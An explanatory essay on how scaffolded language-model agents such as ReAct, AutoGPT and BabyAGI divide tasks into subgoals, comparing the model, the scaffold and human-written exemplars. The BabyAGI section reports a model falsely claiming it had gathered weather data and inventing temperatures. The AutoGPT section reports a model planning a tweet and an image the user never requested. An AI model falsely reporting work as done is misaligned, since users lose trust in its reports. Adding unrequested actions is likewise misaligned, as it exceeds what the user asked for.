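# Where task decomposition lives in scaffolded language-model agents

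## What is a scaffolded language-model agent, and what does breaking down a task involve?

A scaffolded language-model agent is a system that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on what it writes. Coding assistants are a familiar example. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and its abilities are encoded in its weights, the numbers set by training. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is everything built around the model: the program that makes the calls, the prompts it sends, the tools it can run, its memory and its rules for stopping.

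People give such a system a task in ordinary words, often in a single sentence. The system works through the task by pursuing subgoals, which are intermediate results that serve it. The user usually has not listed these subgoals, so some part of the system has to supply them. It is harder than it looks to tell whether that part is the model, the scaffold, or only the two working together.

### From one call to a loop

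Suppose a user types, "The export function drops the last row of the spreadsheet. Please fix it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. In a single call to the model, software turns the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to produce new tokens, one after another, and software turns the new tokens back into text. The model works only from its weights and the text it receives in that call, which is its context.

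One call to the model cannot fix the spreadsheet. The model may write a correct command for opening the file that contains the export function, but the command is only text until a program runs it. The call is over before the file's contents come back, so the model cannot use them. Without a scaffold, the model can at best guess at the bug and tell the user what to change.

The scaffold closes this gap. As Bolin explains, each call to the model ends either in a final message to the user or in a tool call, a request for the program to do something such as run a shell command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop, and a bare version of it fits in seven lines:

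```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output to the user
    result = execute(output.tool_call)
    context = context + output + result
```

Working scaffolds add permissions, error handling and other features, but even in the bare loop, the stopping rule and memory affect who divides the task. The scaffold contains the rule (stop when there is no tool call), but the model's output triggers it. Codex sends the full history with every request so that the server doesn't need to keep anything between calls. A subgoal that the model wrote at the third step is available at the fourth only if it is still in the context or the model reads it back from a file. When the history grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with something shorter, so the scaffold helps determine which subgoals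 survive, even when it wrote none of them.

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary in much the same place, defining the scaffold as whatever in the agent is fixed code rather than model output. They also count the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every call, as scaffold. The scaffold stays fixed during a run, while the model generates its output as the run goes on, but a person need not have written the scaffold. In their system, another language model writes it, reads the logs of its runs and then rewrites it.

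### Five decisions in one repair

Task decomposition involves at least five decisions, all of which occur in the export repair.

Breaking down a task includes deciding whether to split it at all. If the bug is a single wrong number, an experienced programmer would open the file and change it, and a written plan would only slow them down.

Breaking down the task also means deciding what the parts are. A reasonable division would be to reproduce the fault with a small spreadsheet, find the code that writes the rows, correct it and run the project's tests. An equally competent programmer might skip the reproduction and look for the same mistake in the other export formats.

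Breaking down a task also involves choosing which part to do next. Reproducing the bug first provides a way to check the repair later, but starting with the code is quicker if the mistake is obvious.

Judging when a part is done can be easy or hard. The reproduction is done when a sheet with three rows produces a file with two. It is less clear when "correct the code" is done. It might be when the edit is in the file, when three rows come out, or only when every test passes.

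The last part of breaking down a task is deciding when to revise the subgoals and when to stop. Suppose the loop that writes the rows turns out to be correct, and the last row is missing because the program closes the file before it has finished writing. The subgoal "correct the loop" then needs to be replaced. Once the program outputs three rows, work should stop rather than continue into tidying the neighbouring functions.

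Designs differ in how they handle that last decision. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) separates proactive decomposition, which produces a complete plan before any action, from progressive decomposition, which extends or changes the plan as results come in. ReAct, an early and influential agent design, works progressively, mixing reasoning and action. In the export repair, the two approaches diverge at the discovery about the unfinished file. A system that wrote its whole plan beforehand and cannot replan will go on to change a loop that was never wrong.

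In recent systems, the five decisions are often split between components. *OneDayAgent* (2026) uses a prompt that leaves the model to judge whether a task needs splitting and to write a title and description for each subtask. The same prompt sets a maximum number of subtasks, requires each to be independently executable, and fixes strict serial order. For the export bug, the model would write "reproduce the missing row", but the scaffold would already have ruled out running two investigations in parallel. The independence requirement may well affect the content of subtasks too, since "correct the line found in the previous part" is awkward if every subtask has to stand on its own.

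*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, detaches the question of whether to split from the question of what the parts are. It gives each query *q* a complexity score *C*(*q*), and decomposition happens only if

*C*(*q*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Above the threshold, the system produces a set of subtasks and a graph of which depends on which. A bug report that scores below it goes through whole, however well the model might have divided it. Each subtask also has to carry one of seven specialisations, such as "research" or "coding", so the designers' categories are in place before any particular task arrives.

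*ReCAP* (2025) uses a third arrangement. The model writes an ordered list of subtasks, but the code attempts only the first. If that item corresponds to an action the environment can execute, the code executes it. If not, the procedure runs again on that item to break it down further. After each item, the model receives the rest of the list and writes a revised version, and the cycle ends when the list is empty. In the export repair, the model could remove "correct the loop" as soon as the real cause was known. The model would write that revision, but the algorithm calls for one after every item.

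### Earlier answers from classical planning

Long before language models, builders of AI systems had to decide where to put the knowledge of how to divide a task. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began in 1957, used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the desired one, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not yet be applied, making it applicable became a new subgoal. GPS had three types of goal (transform one object into another, reduce a difference, apply an operation), and each could generate goals of the other types, producing a tree of subgoals.

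GPS generated that tree itself, but it did not work out which operations reduce which differences. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a general core with no facts about any subject and a separate "task environment" for each kind of problem. The task environment held the operators, a ranking of differences by difficulty or importance, and a "table of connections" that linked each difference to the operators worth trying. People wrote all of this by hand. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer storage. Symbolic logic needed another 2,100, and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle needed 900. Newell conceded that adding a new kind of task still took "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works".

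Hierarchical task network planning, which Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace back to a 1975 planner called NOAH, went further and had people write the decompositions themselves. Its basic unit is the method, a rule for breaking one task into smaller ones. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) gives the current definition as a tuple,

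*m* = (head(*m*), task(*m*), pre(*m*), subtasks(*m*)),

in which the head names the method, task(*m*) is the task it can break down, pre(*m*) is the condition that must hold before the planner may use it, and subtasks(*m*) is the sequence of smaller tasks that results.

*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that won an award at the 2002 International Planning Competition. One of its example methods is for flying a passenger between two cities when the aircraft is not already in the passenger's city. The subtasks are to move the aircraft there, board the passenger, move the aircraft to the destination and let the passenger off. The planner takes a task that doesn't have to wait for any other. If the task is primitive, meaning a single action can accomplish it, the planner adds that action to the plan. If it is compound, the planner chooses a method whose precondition holds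 and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. When a choice leads to a dead end, the planner backtracks and tries another. For it to handle the export bug, someone would have had to write a method in advance for repairing faulty functions. The planner could choose among such methods and combine them, but it could not invent new ones.

SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, entered the competition in 2000, and the judges disqualified it from two domains (families of problems) because it produced wrong plans. Nau and colleagues attributed the errors to mistakes their own team made when writing those domains by hand. According to Georgievski and Aiello, a dispute followed over whether giving a planner such rich knowledge was cheating.

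In *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, Long and Fox (2011), who organised the 2002 event, distinguish fully automated planners from those with hand-coded knowledge. They report that SHOP2 attempted all 904 problems open to the hand-coded group and solved almost all of them. They had also hoped to assess how much effort went into writing the knowledge, but found no useful way to quantify it. The results therefore don't show how much of SHOP2's success was due to the people who wrote its knowledge.

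Anyone who wanted to know why SHOP2 planned to board the passenger before moving the aircraft to its destination could open the file of methods and read the rule. A language-model agent has no such file. A rule like "reproduce the bug before you repair it" may be a sentence in the prompt, a tendency that training left in the weights, or both.

### Three answers, and three senses of "lives in"

The argument that task decomposition happens in the model starts from how little the agent loop contains. Its seven lines contain nothing about spreadsheets, bugs or tests, and the same lines could be used to plan a holiday. If the output includes the idea of trying a three-row sheet, it seems that idea could only have come from the model.

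The argument that the scaffold handles decomposition starts from systems with considerably more than seven lines. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, write that planning scaffolds determine whether an agent decomposes tasks, reflects on errors or replans. The threshold in *EffGen* is a clear example. The argument is more convincing for whether to split a task and when to revise the plan than for what the subtasks are, since even a strict scaffold often leaves that choice to the model.

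The remaining view is that decomposition belongs to the whole system. The model writes a subgoal, the scaffold's tool returns the contents of a file, and those contents change the next subgoal, so neither part produced the sequence alone. Zhu and colleagues note that small differences in the surrounding software can redirect an agent's later actions. They ask evaluators to declare first what they are comparing, rather than concluding that nobody can assign credit. Their example is two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran inside the same scaffold, the four-point difference supports a comparison of the models under that setup, but if each had a scaffold tuned to it, the difference is between two complete systems.

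"Lives in" is also ambiguous, with at least three possible meanings. Saying that decomposition lives in one part of an agent can mean that the part wrote the subgoal (authorship), that changing the part would change the subgoal (dependence), or that the part carries into a new setting the ability to break down tasks (portability).

Sometimes the three agree, as in a workflow, where code fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills in each one. If the last step is "run the tests", that subgoal is written in the scaffold, changing the scaffold would change it, and any system that reuses the code also gets the step.

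Suppose the agent runs in an open loop, and its prompt includes the sentence "Before editing any code, write a test that reproduces the bug." Given the export request, the model writes, "First I'll add a test that exports three rows and checks that three arrive." The subgoal is the model's by authorship, since the prompt mentions neither an export nor three rows, but it may be the scaffold's by dependence, since without that sentence in the prompt the model might have started editing the code right away.

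The habit of beginning with a test could carry over to a new setup with either the model or the prompt. If the same model still begins with a test in a scaffold that doesn't tell it to, the habit comes from the weights. If a different model begins with a test once it is given that instruction, the prompt supplies at least the wording of the plan. But a weak model might say it will write a test and then write one that passes with the bug still in place, because the prompt gave it the subgoal without the ability to achieve it.

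Testing for dependence can also mislead. Suppose training had already given the model the habit of reproducing bugs first. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes, would then show no effect from deleting the sentence from the prompt. The sentence might still have led to the subgoal in the original run, even though the trained habit would have produced the same subgoal without it.

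## Who chooses the subgoals in a ReAct agent?

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way of prompting a language model to write down its reasoning between actions. The agent's loop is close to the bare seven-line version, with no separate planner, no list of subtasks held in code and no score for deciding whether to split a task. Any sensible division of a task therefore has to come from the model's weights or the prompt. The original prompts contained complete records of people doing similar tasks, with the subgoals written in.

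### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues describe an agent that at step *t* has the context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* is an action the agent took. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. Ordinarily, actions come from a set *A* of things the environment can execute, such as opening a fridge. ReAct enlarges that set to

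*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

where *L* is the space of language. An action *â*ₜ taken from *L* is called a thought. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation, so all it does is lengthen the context:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ).

In the household game described below, the reply to each thought is simply "OK."

A subgoal in ReAct is text that the model writes at one step and receives again as input at later steps. A person can edit that text partway through a run. Yao and colleagues edited two thoughts in a game the agent was failing, and the agent then succeeded.

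How often the model writes a thought depends on the kind of task. For question answering, the exemplars (worked examples placed in the prompt for the model to imitate) have a thought before every action. For games with dozens of actions, thoughts are sparse, and the model decides when to write one. Strictly alternating thoughts and actions seems to make the model's reasoning worse. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs of ReAct and 50 of a method that reasons without acting. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the other method's. They attribute the difference to the rigid format and report that the model frequently gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

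### What the exemplars already contain

The main experiments used Google's PaLM-540B and left its weights unchanged. Everything specific to ReAct was in the exemplars. People wrote these by solving a few tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions.

The experiments most relevant to subgoals used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads what happens. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, cleaning it first, heating it first, cooling it first, examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps.

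One exemplar is a game in which the player has to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The opening thought includes "I need to find and take a lettuce, then clean it with sinkbasin", followed by the final step of putting it on the table. The next thought lists places where a lettuce might be and includes a plan to check them one by one. Once the player finds the lettuce, a thought records this and gives the next step, which is to take it. Once the player has taken it, another thought gives the step of going to the sink.

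Yao and colleagues designed these thoughts to decompose the goal, track whether a subgoal is complete, determine the next subgoal, and supply common-sense knowledge about where things are and what to do with them. These functions cover most of task decomposition. The main one missing is revision, because nothing goes badly wrong in the examples.

ReAct also matched the exemplars to the type of task. An agent that had to clean a knife had just received two records of people cleaning something. In the published run, its first thought is the lettuce sentence with "knife" in place of "lettuce" and "countertop" in place of "diningtable".

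The model did add drawers and countertops to its list of likely places for a knife, neither of which is in the exemplar's list for a lettuce, though it also listed the garbage can and the toaster. It then went to six closed cabinets and drawers and left each one without opening it, although the exemplar shows the player opening a closed fridge. It found the knife on a countertop, cleaned it and completed the task.

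### What the ALFWorld scores show

Yao and colleagues tested the agent on 134 games that were not in the training set. They annotated three example games for each task type and made six prompts by taking two at a time in every order. For comparison, they made acting-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same records. (The acting-only prompt printed in their appendix still contains one thought, which announces the last subgoal. It may be a slip in the appendix or in the experiment.)

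The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, and the best acting-only prompt in 45%. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and its worst prompt scored 48%. Changing or reordering the human-written examples therefore changed the success rate by as much as 23 points, almost as much as the 26-point difference between the best prompts with and without thoughts.

Results also varied by task type. The published breakdown appears to use the best prompt for each type separately. On that basis, ReAct led by 96% to 74% on heating but only by 92% to 88% on placing one object, and both methods scored 41% on placing two objects. The tie counts somewhat against the idea that written subgoals explain ReAct's advantage, because placing two objects has the most subgoals to track.

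The failures show more directly what thoughts might contribute. In the same knife game, the acting-only agent picked up the knife, walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife there, with no sink. Nothing happened, and the agent repeated the same few commands until the run ended. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have identified going to the sink as the next subgoal.

The ReAct paper also tested prompts whose thoughts do little more than restate the current subgoal, in the style of an earlier robotics system called Inner Monologue. The best of these prompts scored 53%, 18 points below the best ReAct prompt. The paper attributes many of its mistakes to a lack of high-level goal decomposition, but that explanation doesn't fit the paper's own exemplar well, because the exemplar still opens by dividing the task into finding, cleaning and placing the lettuce. The rewriting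 removed the thoughts that mark a subgoal as finished, name the next one or suggest where to look. The gap is therefore better evidence about the value of tracking subgoals and deciding where to search than about the value of dividing up a goal.

In the knife game under this prompt, the model wrote, "I need to find and take a clean knife, then put it in countertop", which turns the cleaning step into a description of the knife. It then put the dirty knife on the counter and kept trying to put it there again. The exemplar divides the task into three steps, so the model came up with the incorrect two-step division itself.

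The results also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 completed 78% of the games with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. On HotpotQA, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters couldn't yet imitate the ReAct exemplars, and did worse with them than with any of the three other prompting methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did better than the other three.

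### Changing the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which parts of ReAct prompts mattered. In April and May 2024 they reran ALFWorld on newer models with varied exemplars. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, ten of each type, to limit the cost.

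One version put all the thoughts in a single block before the first action. In a placebo version, every thought read "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". A third version had no thoughts but included two commands that fail. In a fourth, both examples came from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

| Model | Original ReAct exemplars | Thoughts moved to the front | Placebo thoughts | No thoughts, two failed commands | Exemplars from another task type |
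|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether thoughts alternate with actions, or even what the thoughts contain. They argue that the agent succeeds because the exemplars closely resemble the task, and that the model retrieves an approximate match from its context instead of reasoning.

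The GPT results support the claim about thoughts. The models did about as well or better when the thoughts in the exemplars gave empty advice instead of subgoals. All three also scored higher with exemplars that left out the thoughts and included two failed commands than with the original exemplars. If these models were learning from the prompt how to divide a task, they could apparently do so from a list of commands alone.

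Claude 3 Opus fits this pattern less well. Placebo thoughts cut its score from 56.6% (34 games) to 30% (18 games). But it scored 53.3% with no thoughts in the exemplars, so the repeated platitude, rather than the loss of the subgoals, may have lowered the score. Consistent with this, Claude also scored 30% with a version that kept the failed commands and added thoughts explaining why each one had failed.

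All of these scores also depend on how well each model handles an unusual text format. The Claude models completed no games until Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give only one action at a time, without extra information. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to about 1%. With the original exemplars, GPT-4's success rate was about half that of GPT-3.5 Instruct, which is unlikely to reflect their relative ability to plan.

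### Did the models lack a plan or a command?

The collapse with exemplars from another task type is the most dramatic result in the study, but it may have a mundane explanation. The prompt's opening line instructs the model to interact with a household and introduces two examples, but doesn't list the commands the game accepts, so the model has to learn them from the exemplars.

Under Verma and colleagues' mapping, an agent asked to heat an object received two examples of placing one. It could have had a good plan (find the egg, heat it, put it on the table) and still lacked the wording for the second step. Agents asked to cool an object or examine it under a lamp had the same problem.

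A related test has a more obvious flaw. Verma and colleagues tested whether the models could handle synonyms by replacing the names of objects and places in the exemplars, such as "fridge" with "refrigerator". In the example they print, the replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "potato" into "saucepanato" and the command "open" into "oballpointpen". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% on this test, although GPT-3.5 Instruct improved slightly. Verma and colleagues count the drop as evidence of brittleness, but some of it may come from the model learning a command that doesn't exist.

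With only one of the two exemplars replaced, Claude 3 Opus scored 60% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.3%, both slightly above their original scores, while GPT-3.5 Instruct fell to 17.9%. The one matching exemplar contains both the missing command and a suitable plan, so either could explain why two of the models recovered.

Two further experiments, both on GPT-3.5 Instruct, are more informative because the exemplars contained every command the task required. In the first, the exemplars showed an agent putting one object somewhere, and the task was to put two objects there. Success fell from 52% with matching exemplars to 9%. The exemplars lacked the subgoal of going back for another object. A missing command can't explain the drop, because the second object needs the same commands as the first.

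The other experiment gave the agent exemplars of heating an object when its task was simply to place one. A heating example includes finding the object, taking it and putting it down, so the agent only had to leave out the heating step. Success fell from 18% to 0%. This result is weaker than it looks because the 134 games are split among six task types, an average of about 22 each, so 18% is probably around four games. Even with matching exemplars, the model also did much worse at placing one object than at placing two, which is strange.

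GPT-4's score of zero provides some indirect support. In ten of its 60 games, it had to place two objects after seeing heating exemplars, which again contain all the necessary commands. It failed all ten, though it performed badly enough with the original exemplars that this might not mean much.

Missing commands probably account for a good part of the collapse, but not all of it. The two-object result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 Instruct took the sequence of subgoals from its exemplars and didn't extend it when the task required more. This doesn't show that the model was unable to work out the longer sequence, because two exemplars that both end after one object might have led it to treat that as the right way to finish. An experiment that listed the commands and gave no exemplars could have distinguished inability from the effect of misleading exemplars, but Verma and colleagues kept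 exemplars in every condition. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) later published their critique of ReAct-style prompting in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

### ReAct without exemplars

Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and a ReAct agent no longer needs worked examples. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain ReAct agent as the baseline for a more elaborate design. The baseline's system prompt explains the cycle of thought, action and observation and sets out formatting rules, but gives no examples. It requires exactly one thought and one action per response and adds, "Do NOT plan multiple steps ahead."

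The 2026 prompt allows only progressive decomposition, in which the model divides the task one step at a time. Under that rule, the opening thought about the lettuce would be a mistake, because it lays out the whole task before the player has moved. The original exemplars encouraged the model to make a complete plan and then track it. Both systems are called ReAct, but their scaffolds push the model towards different ways of dividing a task.

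The plain agent worked reasonably well under this restriction. Vohra and colleagues tested it on 165 GAIA questions, which require retrieval and reasoning with tools, and on 489 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to resolve real GitHub issues. Averaged over three attempts, it solved 34.9% of the GAIA questions and 37.0% of the software problems with Qwen3-Coder-480B, 50.3% and 48.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 61.6% and 65.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. The median Opus run on the software problems took 38 steps, so the model repeatedly chose what to do next with no worked example to copy.

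In these runs, whether the agent made testing a subgoal also depended largely on the model. The system prompt was the same for each model and contained no instructions about testing code. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the SWE-bench runs without knowing their outcomes and judged that the agent had tested its work appropriately in 4.6% of runs with Qwen3, 80.1% with Sonnet and 78.2% with Opus. The only judge came from the same company as two of the models, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

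The effect of forbidding longer plans is unknown, because Vohra and colleagues never ran the agent without that rule. They used the same system prompt for their baseline and for the main model in their own design, so that any difference would come from the added components. The rule may have improved the agent by keeping it close to the evidence, made it worse by preventing useful preparation, or had little effect because the model planned ahead anyway without writing the plan down.

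The scaffold in DeReAct takes over the decision of when the work is finished, which is a different part of task decomposition. A separate model call, the Context Manager, keeps a summary of what the environment has confirmed and can reject a completion report from the main model. It is instructed not to suggest the next action, so the main model still chooses what to do next. In the final version for SWE-bench, the Context Manager may accept a solution only after test results show that the tests pass. This rule makes testing a subgoal that the agent can hardly avoid, though the agent still chooses how to test.

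Adding the Context Manager alone raised scores on GAIA by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3, 4.4 for Sonnet and 1.0 for Opus. On SWE-bench it raised Sonnet's score by 3.3 points but lowered Qwen3's by 3.5, even though it rejected about 93% of Qwen3's attempts to finish. Vohra and colleagues point to the poor quality of the Context Manager's summaries in those runs. Giving another component control over stopping can help a weaker model, but only if that component correctly detects when the work is done.

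### Authorship, dependence and portability

Judged by who writes them, the subgoals in a ReAct run are mostly the model's. In the early ALFWorld runs, however, the model contributed little, because people had already written the sentence that divided the task and the model changed only the names of the object and the places. The 2026 prompt has no such sentence to adapt, so the model does more of the dividing itself, although the scaffold limits it to one step at a time.

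The main influence on an agent's subgoals has shifted over the years. With models from 2022 to 2024, changing the exemplars could change or destroy the sequence of subgoals, as the two-object experiment shows, even when rewording the thoughts made little difference. The choice of model also mattered, but a better model didn't reliably make up for unsuitable exemplars. With models from 2025, the clearest evidence suggests that subgoals depend on the weights, since two models tested routinely and another hardly tested at all under the same system prompt. The scaffold still affects when a run ends and probably how far ahead the model plans.

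The original exemplars transferred very well from PaLM to GPT-3, but Claude needed an extra instruction to use them, and they were nearly useless for other types of task. The 2025 models took on both web research and software repair with one prompt that contained no subgoals for either, so the part of the decomposition ability that transfers between tasks is in the weights. None of these studies shows whether the newer models would also ignore an exemplar that divided the task badly.

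## Who chooses the subgoals in AutoGPT and other task-list agents?

In a ReAct agent, the subgoals are sentences scattered through the context. In the spring of 2023, two open-source projects gave agents something closer to a to-do list. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI at about the same time. Users typed in a goal and left the software to work out the steps.

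AutoGPT's model writes a new plan at every step, but the program only displays it. BabyAGI's program keeps a task list and works through it, although the model writes every entry after the first.

### The plan field in AutoGPT

A developer who took the program apart published its main prompt on OpenAI's forum, in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The prompt gives the model a role and the user's goals, followed by constraints, a menu of 20 commands and some general advice, such as to criticise its own behaviour constantly. The model has to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with these fields:

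```
thoughts:
    text         the current thought
    reasoning    the reasons for it
    plan         a short bulleted list
    criticism    constructive self-criticism
    speak        a summary for the user
command:
    name, arguments
```

The main loop in a published copy of Auto-GPT (the project's spelling at the time) acts only on the command in the model's reply. It extracts the command's name and arguments, waits for the user's approval unless continuous mode is on, and runs the command. It then saves the model's whole reply in memory along with the result. Auto-GPT's logging code prints the reasoning, plan and criticism on the screen. Neither file contains code that marks plan items as done or blocks commands that depart from the plan. The plan can affect later steps only by returning to the model as text, as a ReAct thought does.

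The forum post gives an example of this, in which the developer ran the prompt through GPT-4 by hand with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. GPT-4 wrote a seven-item plan that began with researching the meanings of flowers, and its first command was a Google search for them. On the next turn, it crossed off the research item by rewriting the plan without it.

The plan ended with making a cover image and tweeting the story and image to the user. The user had not asked for an image or a tweet, but the menu included commands for both. GPT-4 wrote these subgoals, but it probably would not have planned a tweet without that menu. Deleting the tweet command and running the prompt again would show whether the tweet subgoal depended on the scaffold.

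GPT-4 also used a command to start a second agent to think of story ideas. AutoGPT didn't pass the search results to the new agent, so the developer added a way to pass them. He later removed the extra agents because he thought the first model could make the same decisions itself, and says this roughly halved the number of model calls. He doubted the criticism field was necessary, but thought removing the reasoning field caused problems. These are one person's impressions from a few runs.

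### One cycle of BabyAGI

The README for BabyAGI describes a 140-line script that runs in an infinite loop. On each pass, the program takes the first task from a list and uses separate prompts to have the model carry out the task, create new tasks based on the result, and put the list in order. Originally, the model carried out a task only by writing a response to it, and Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima's first version didn't act on those responses.

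LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, published its own version with a sample run in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*. The objective was a weather report for San Francisco that day, and the developers capped the run at three cycles. The list began with a single entry, "Make a todo list", which is the default in the code. After one cycle it had five entries:

1. Gather data on the day's temperature range.
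2. Collect data on rain.
3. Analyse the data and write the report.
4. Check the current weather.
5. Publish the report.

In the second cycle, the code removed the first task from the list and sent it to the execution call. The model replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68°F. It had no lookup tool, so it must have invented the numbers. The code stored the reply and treated the task as complete.

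The task-creation call then took this reply, along with the four remaining tasks and the objective, and wrote five new tasks: calculate the average temperature, determine the probability of rain, look for weather warnings, research historical patterns and compare the forecast with the historical average. The prompt specified that new tasks shouldn't overlap with the remaining ones, but determining the probability of rain surely overlaps with collecting data on rain. The prioritisation call then ordered all nine tasks and sensibly moved checking the current weather to the top. It had previously come after writing the report.

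In the third cycle, the model gave the temperature as 65°F and the day's range as 60 to 70°F, contradicting the range from one cycle earlier. LangChain's version gives the execution call the names of earlier tasks but not their results, so the model's input didn't include its previous answer, which helps explain the contradiction. The run then reached its cap without producing a weather report.

### Who makes the five decisions?

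The table sorts the five decisions involved in task decomposition by who makes them. The BabyAGI column describes LangChain's version.

| Decision | AutoGPT | BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to split the task | The prompt requires a plan in every reply | The code starts with "Make a todo list" unless the user sets another first task |
| What the parts are | The model, with a menu of commands in view | The model, in the task-creation call |
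| Which part comes next | The model, by writing a command | The model orders the list and the code takes the top entry |
| When a part is done | The model, by omitting it from the next plan | The code, once the execution call returns |
| When to revise and when to stop | The prompt requires a new plan at each step, and the model can issue a stop command | The code calls for revision after every task and stops at a cap, if there is one |

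In both systems, people decided in advance that there would be a list and when the model would revise it, and the model wrote the items. The fixed format can lead the model to write a plan when none is needed. The developer who dissected AutoGPT's prompt kept the plan field in his own simplified version. When he asked it to roll a 20-sided die, the model wrote a three-item plan for generating a random number.

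The designs differ most in how they judge whether a subgoal is done. AutoGPT's model can keep an item on its plan if a search returns nothing useful. BabyAGI's code has no such check, so it treats a task as complete when the model outputs "I have gathered data", even if that's false. A better model might report that it couldn't find the temperature, but the code would still remove the task, and the task-creation call would have to add it back.

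### Loops and endless lists

AutoGPT's users soon complained that it got stuck in loops, attempting the same subtask repeatedly. Some developers blamed its memory, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the model's limited context length.

The context of a repeated call would help show whether the scaffold or the model caused the repetition. The scaffold left out information the model needed if the context has no record of the earlier attempt; otherwise, the model repeated itself despite having that record. Missing records are unlikely to explain every loop from that period, because PaLM often repeated itself in ReAct runs that kept the earlier steps in context.

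BabyAGI had a different problem in that it added tasks faster than it removed them, even in LangChain's short run. Each of the first two cycles removed one task and added five, so the list grew from one entry to five and then to nine. At that rate, it would have 1 + 4*n* entries after *n* cycles and would never be empty.

The prompts account for some of this growth. The task-creation prompt calls for new tasks after every result, without mentioning that none might be needed, and the prioritisation prompt forbids removing any. None of the three prompts includes an instruction to check whether the agent has met the objective. Without a cap, the loop in this version would keep running even if the task list were empty.

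Still, nothing in the prompts required research into historical weather patterns for a simple report. Two experiments would help separate the causes. One would keep the model and add a sentence to the prompt allowing the task-creation call to return no tasks. The other would keep the prompts and change the model. If each change alone stopped the growth, the endless list would have depended on both the prompt's repeated requests for tasks and the model's tendency to generate them, so blaming only one would be misleading.

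Nakajima changed the scaffold in a later version, which a directory published by the company E2B describes as running the task-creation call only once and then working through the list. This keeps the list from growing endlessly, but it also prevents the agent from adding a task when it discovers something halfway through.

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, provide some early evidence on how changing the model affects performance. They ran four models in an AutoGPT-style scaffold on the 134 ALFWorld household games. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5%, Claude in 8.2%, GPT-3.5 in 7.5% and Vicuna in none. On the first 50 requests from a simulated shopping site, the scores were 24%, 14%, 12% and 0%, in the same order. Vicuna couldn't produce replies in the required format, so its score on the shopping test doesn't measure its ability to divide a task.

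The shopping results also suggest that GPT-4 was better at judging when to finish. GPT-3.5 bought something in 86% of cases, and 14% of those purchases were fully correct. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of cases, and 35% of those purchases were correct. These differences are rough estimates because each model was run only once on 50 requests.

The scaffold affected performance in the same study. Yang and colleagues report poor results when they described the tools without examples and much better results with one to three examples. They suspect that Claude and GPT-3.5 did badly in ALFWorld because the models hadn't seen a complete game and had to work out for themselves what heating a mug involves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. All these scores are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do in the same scaffold.

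### What triggers a split?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI prompt the model for a task list whatever the task. Other designs from the period vary in how much they leave to the model. Least-to-most prompting (2022) has the model list simpler subproblems and then solve them in order, using the earlier answers. People wrote the examples that show how to divide a problem, and the method divides every problem it is given. Plan-and-Solve (2023) replaces the examples with a general instruction to make a plan and carry it out. This gives the model more freedom in choosing the parts, but it still divides the task because of an instruction that people wrote.

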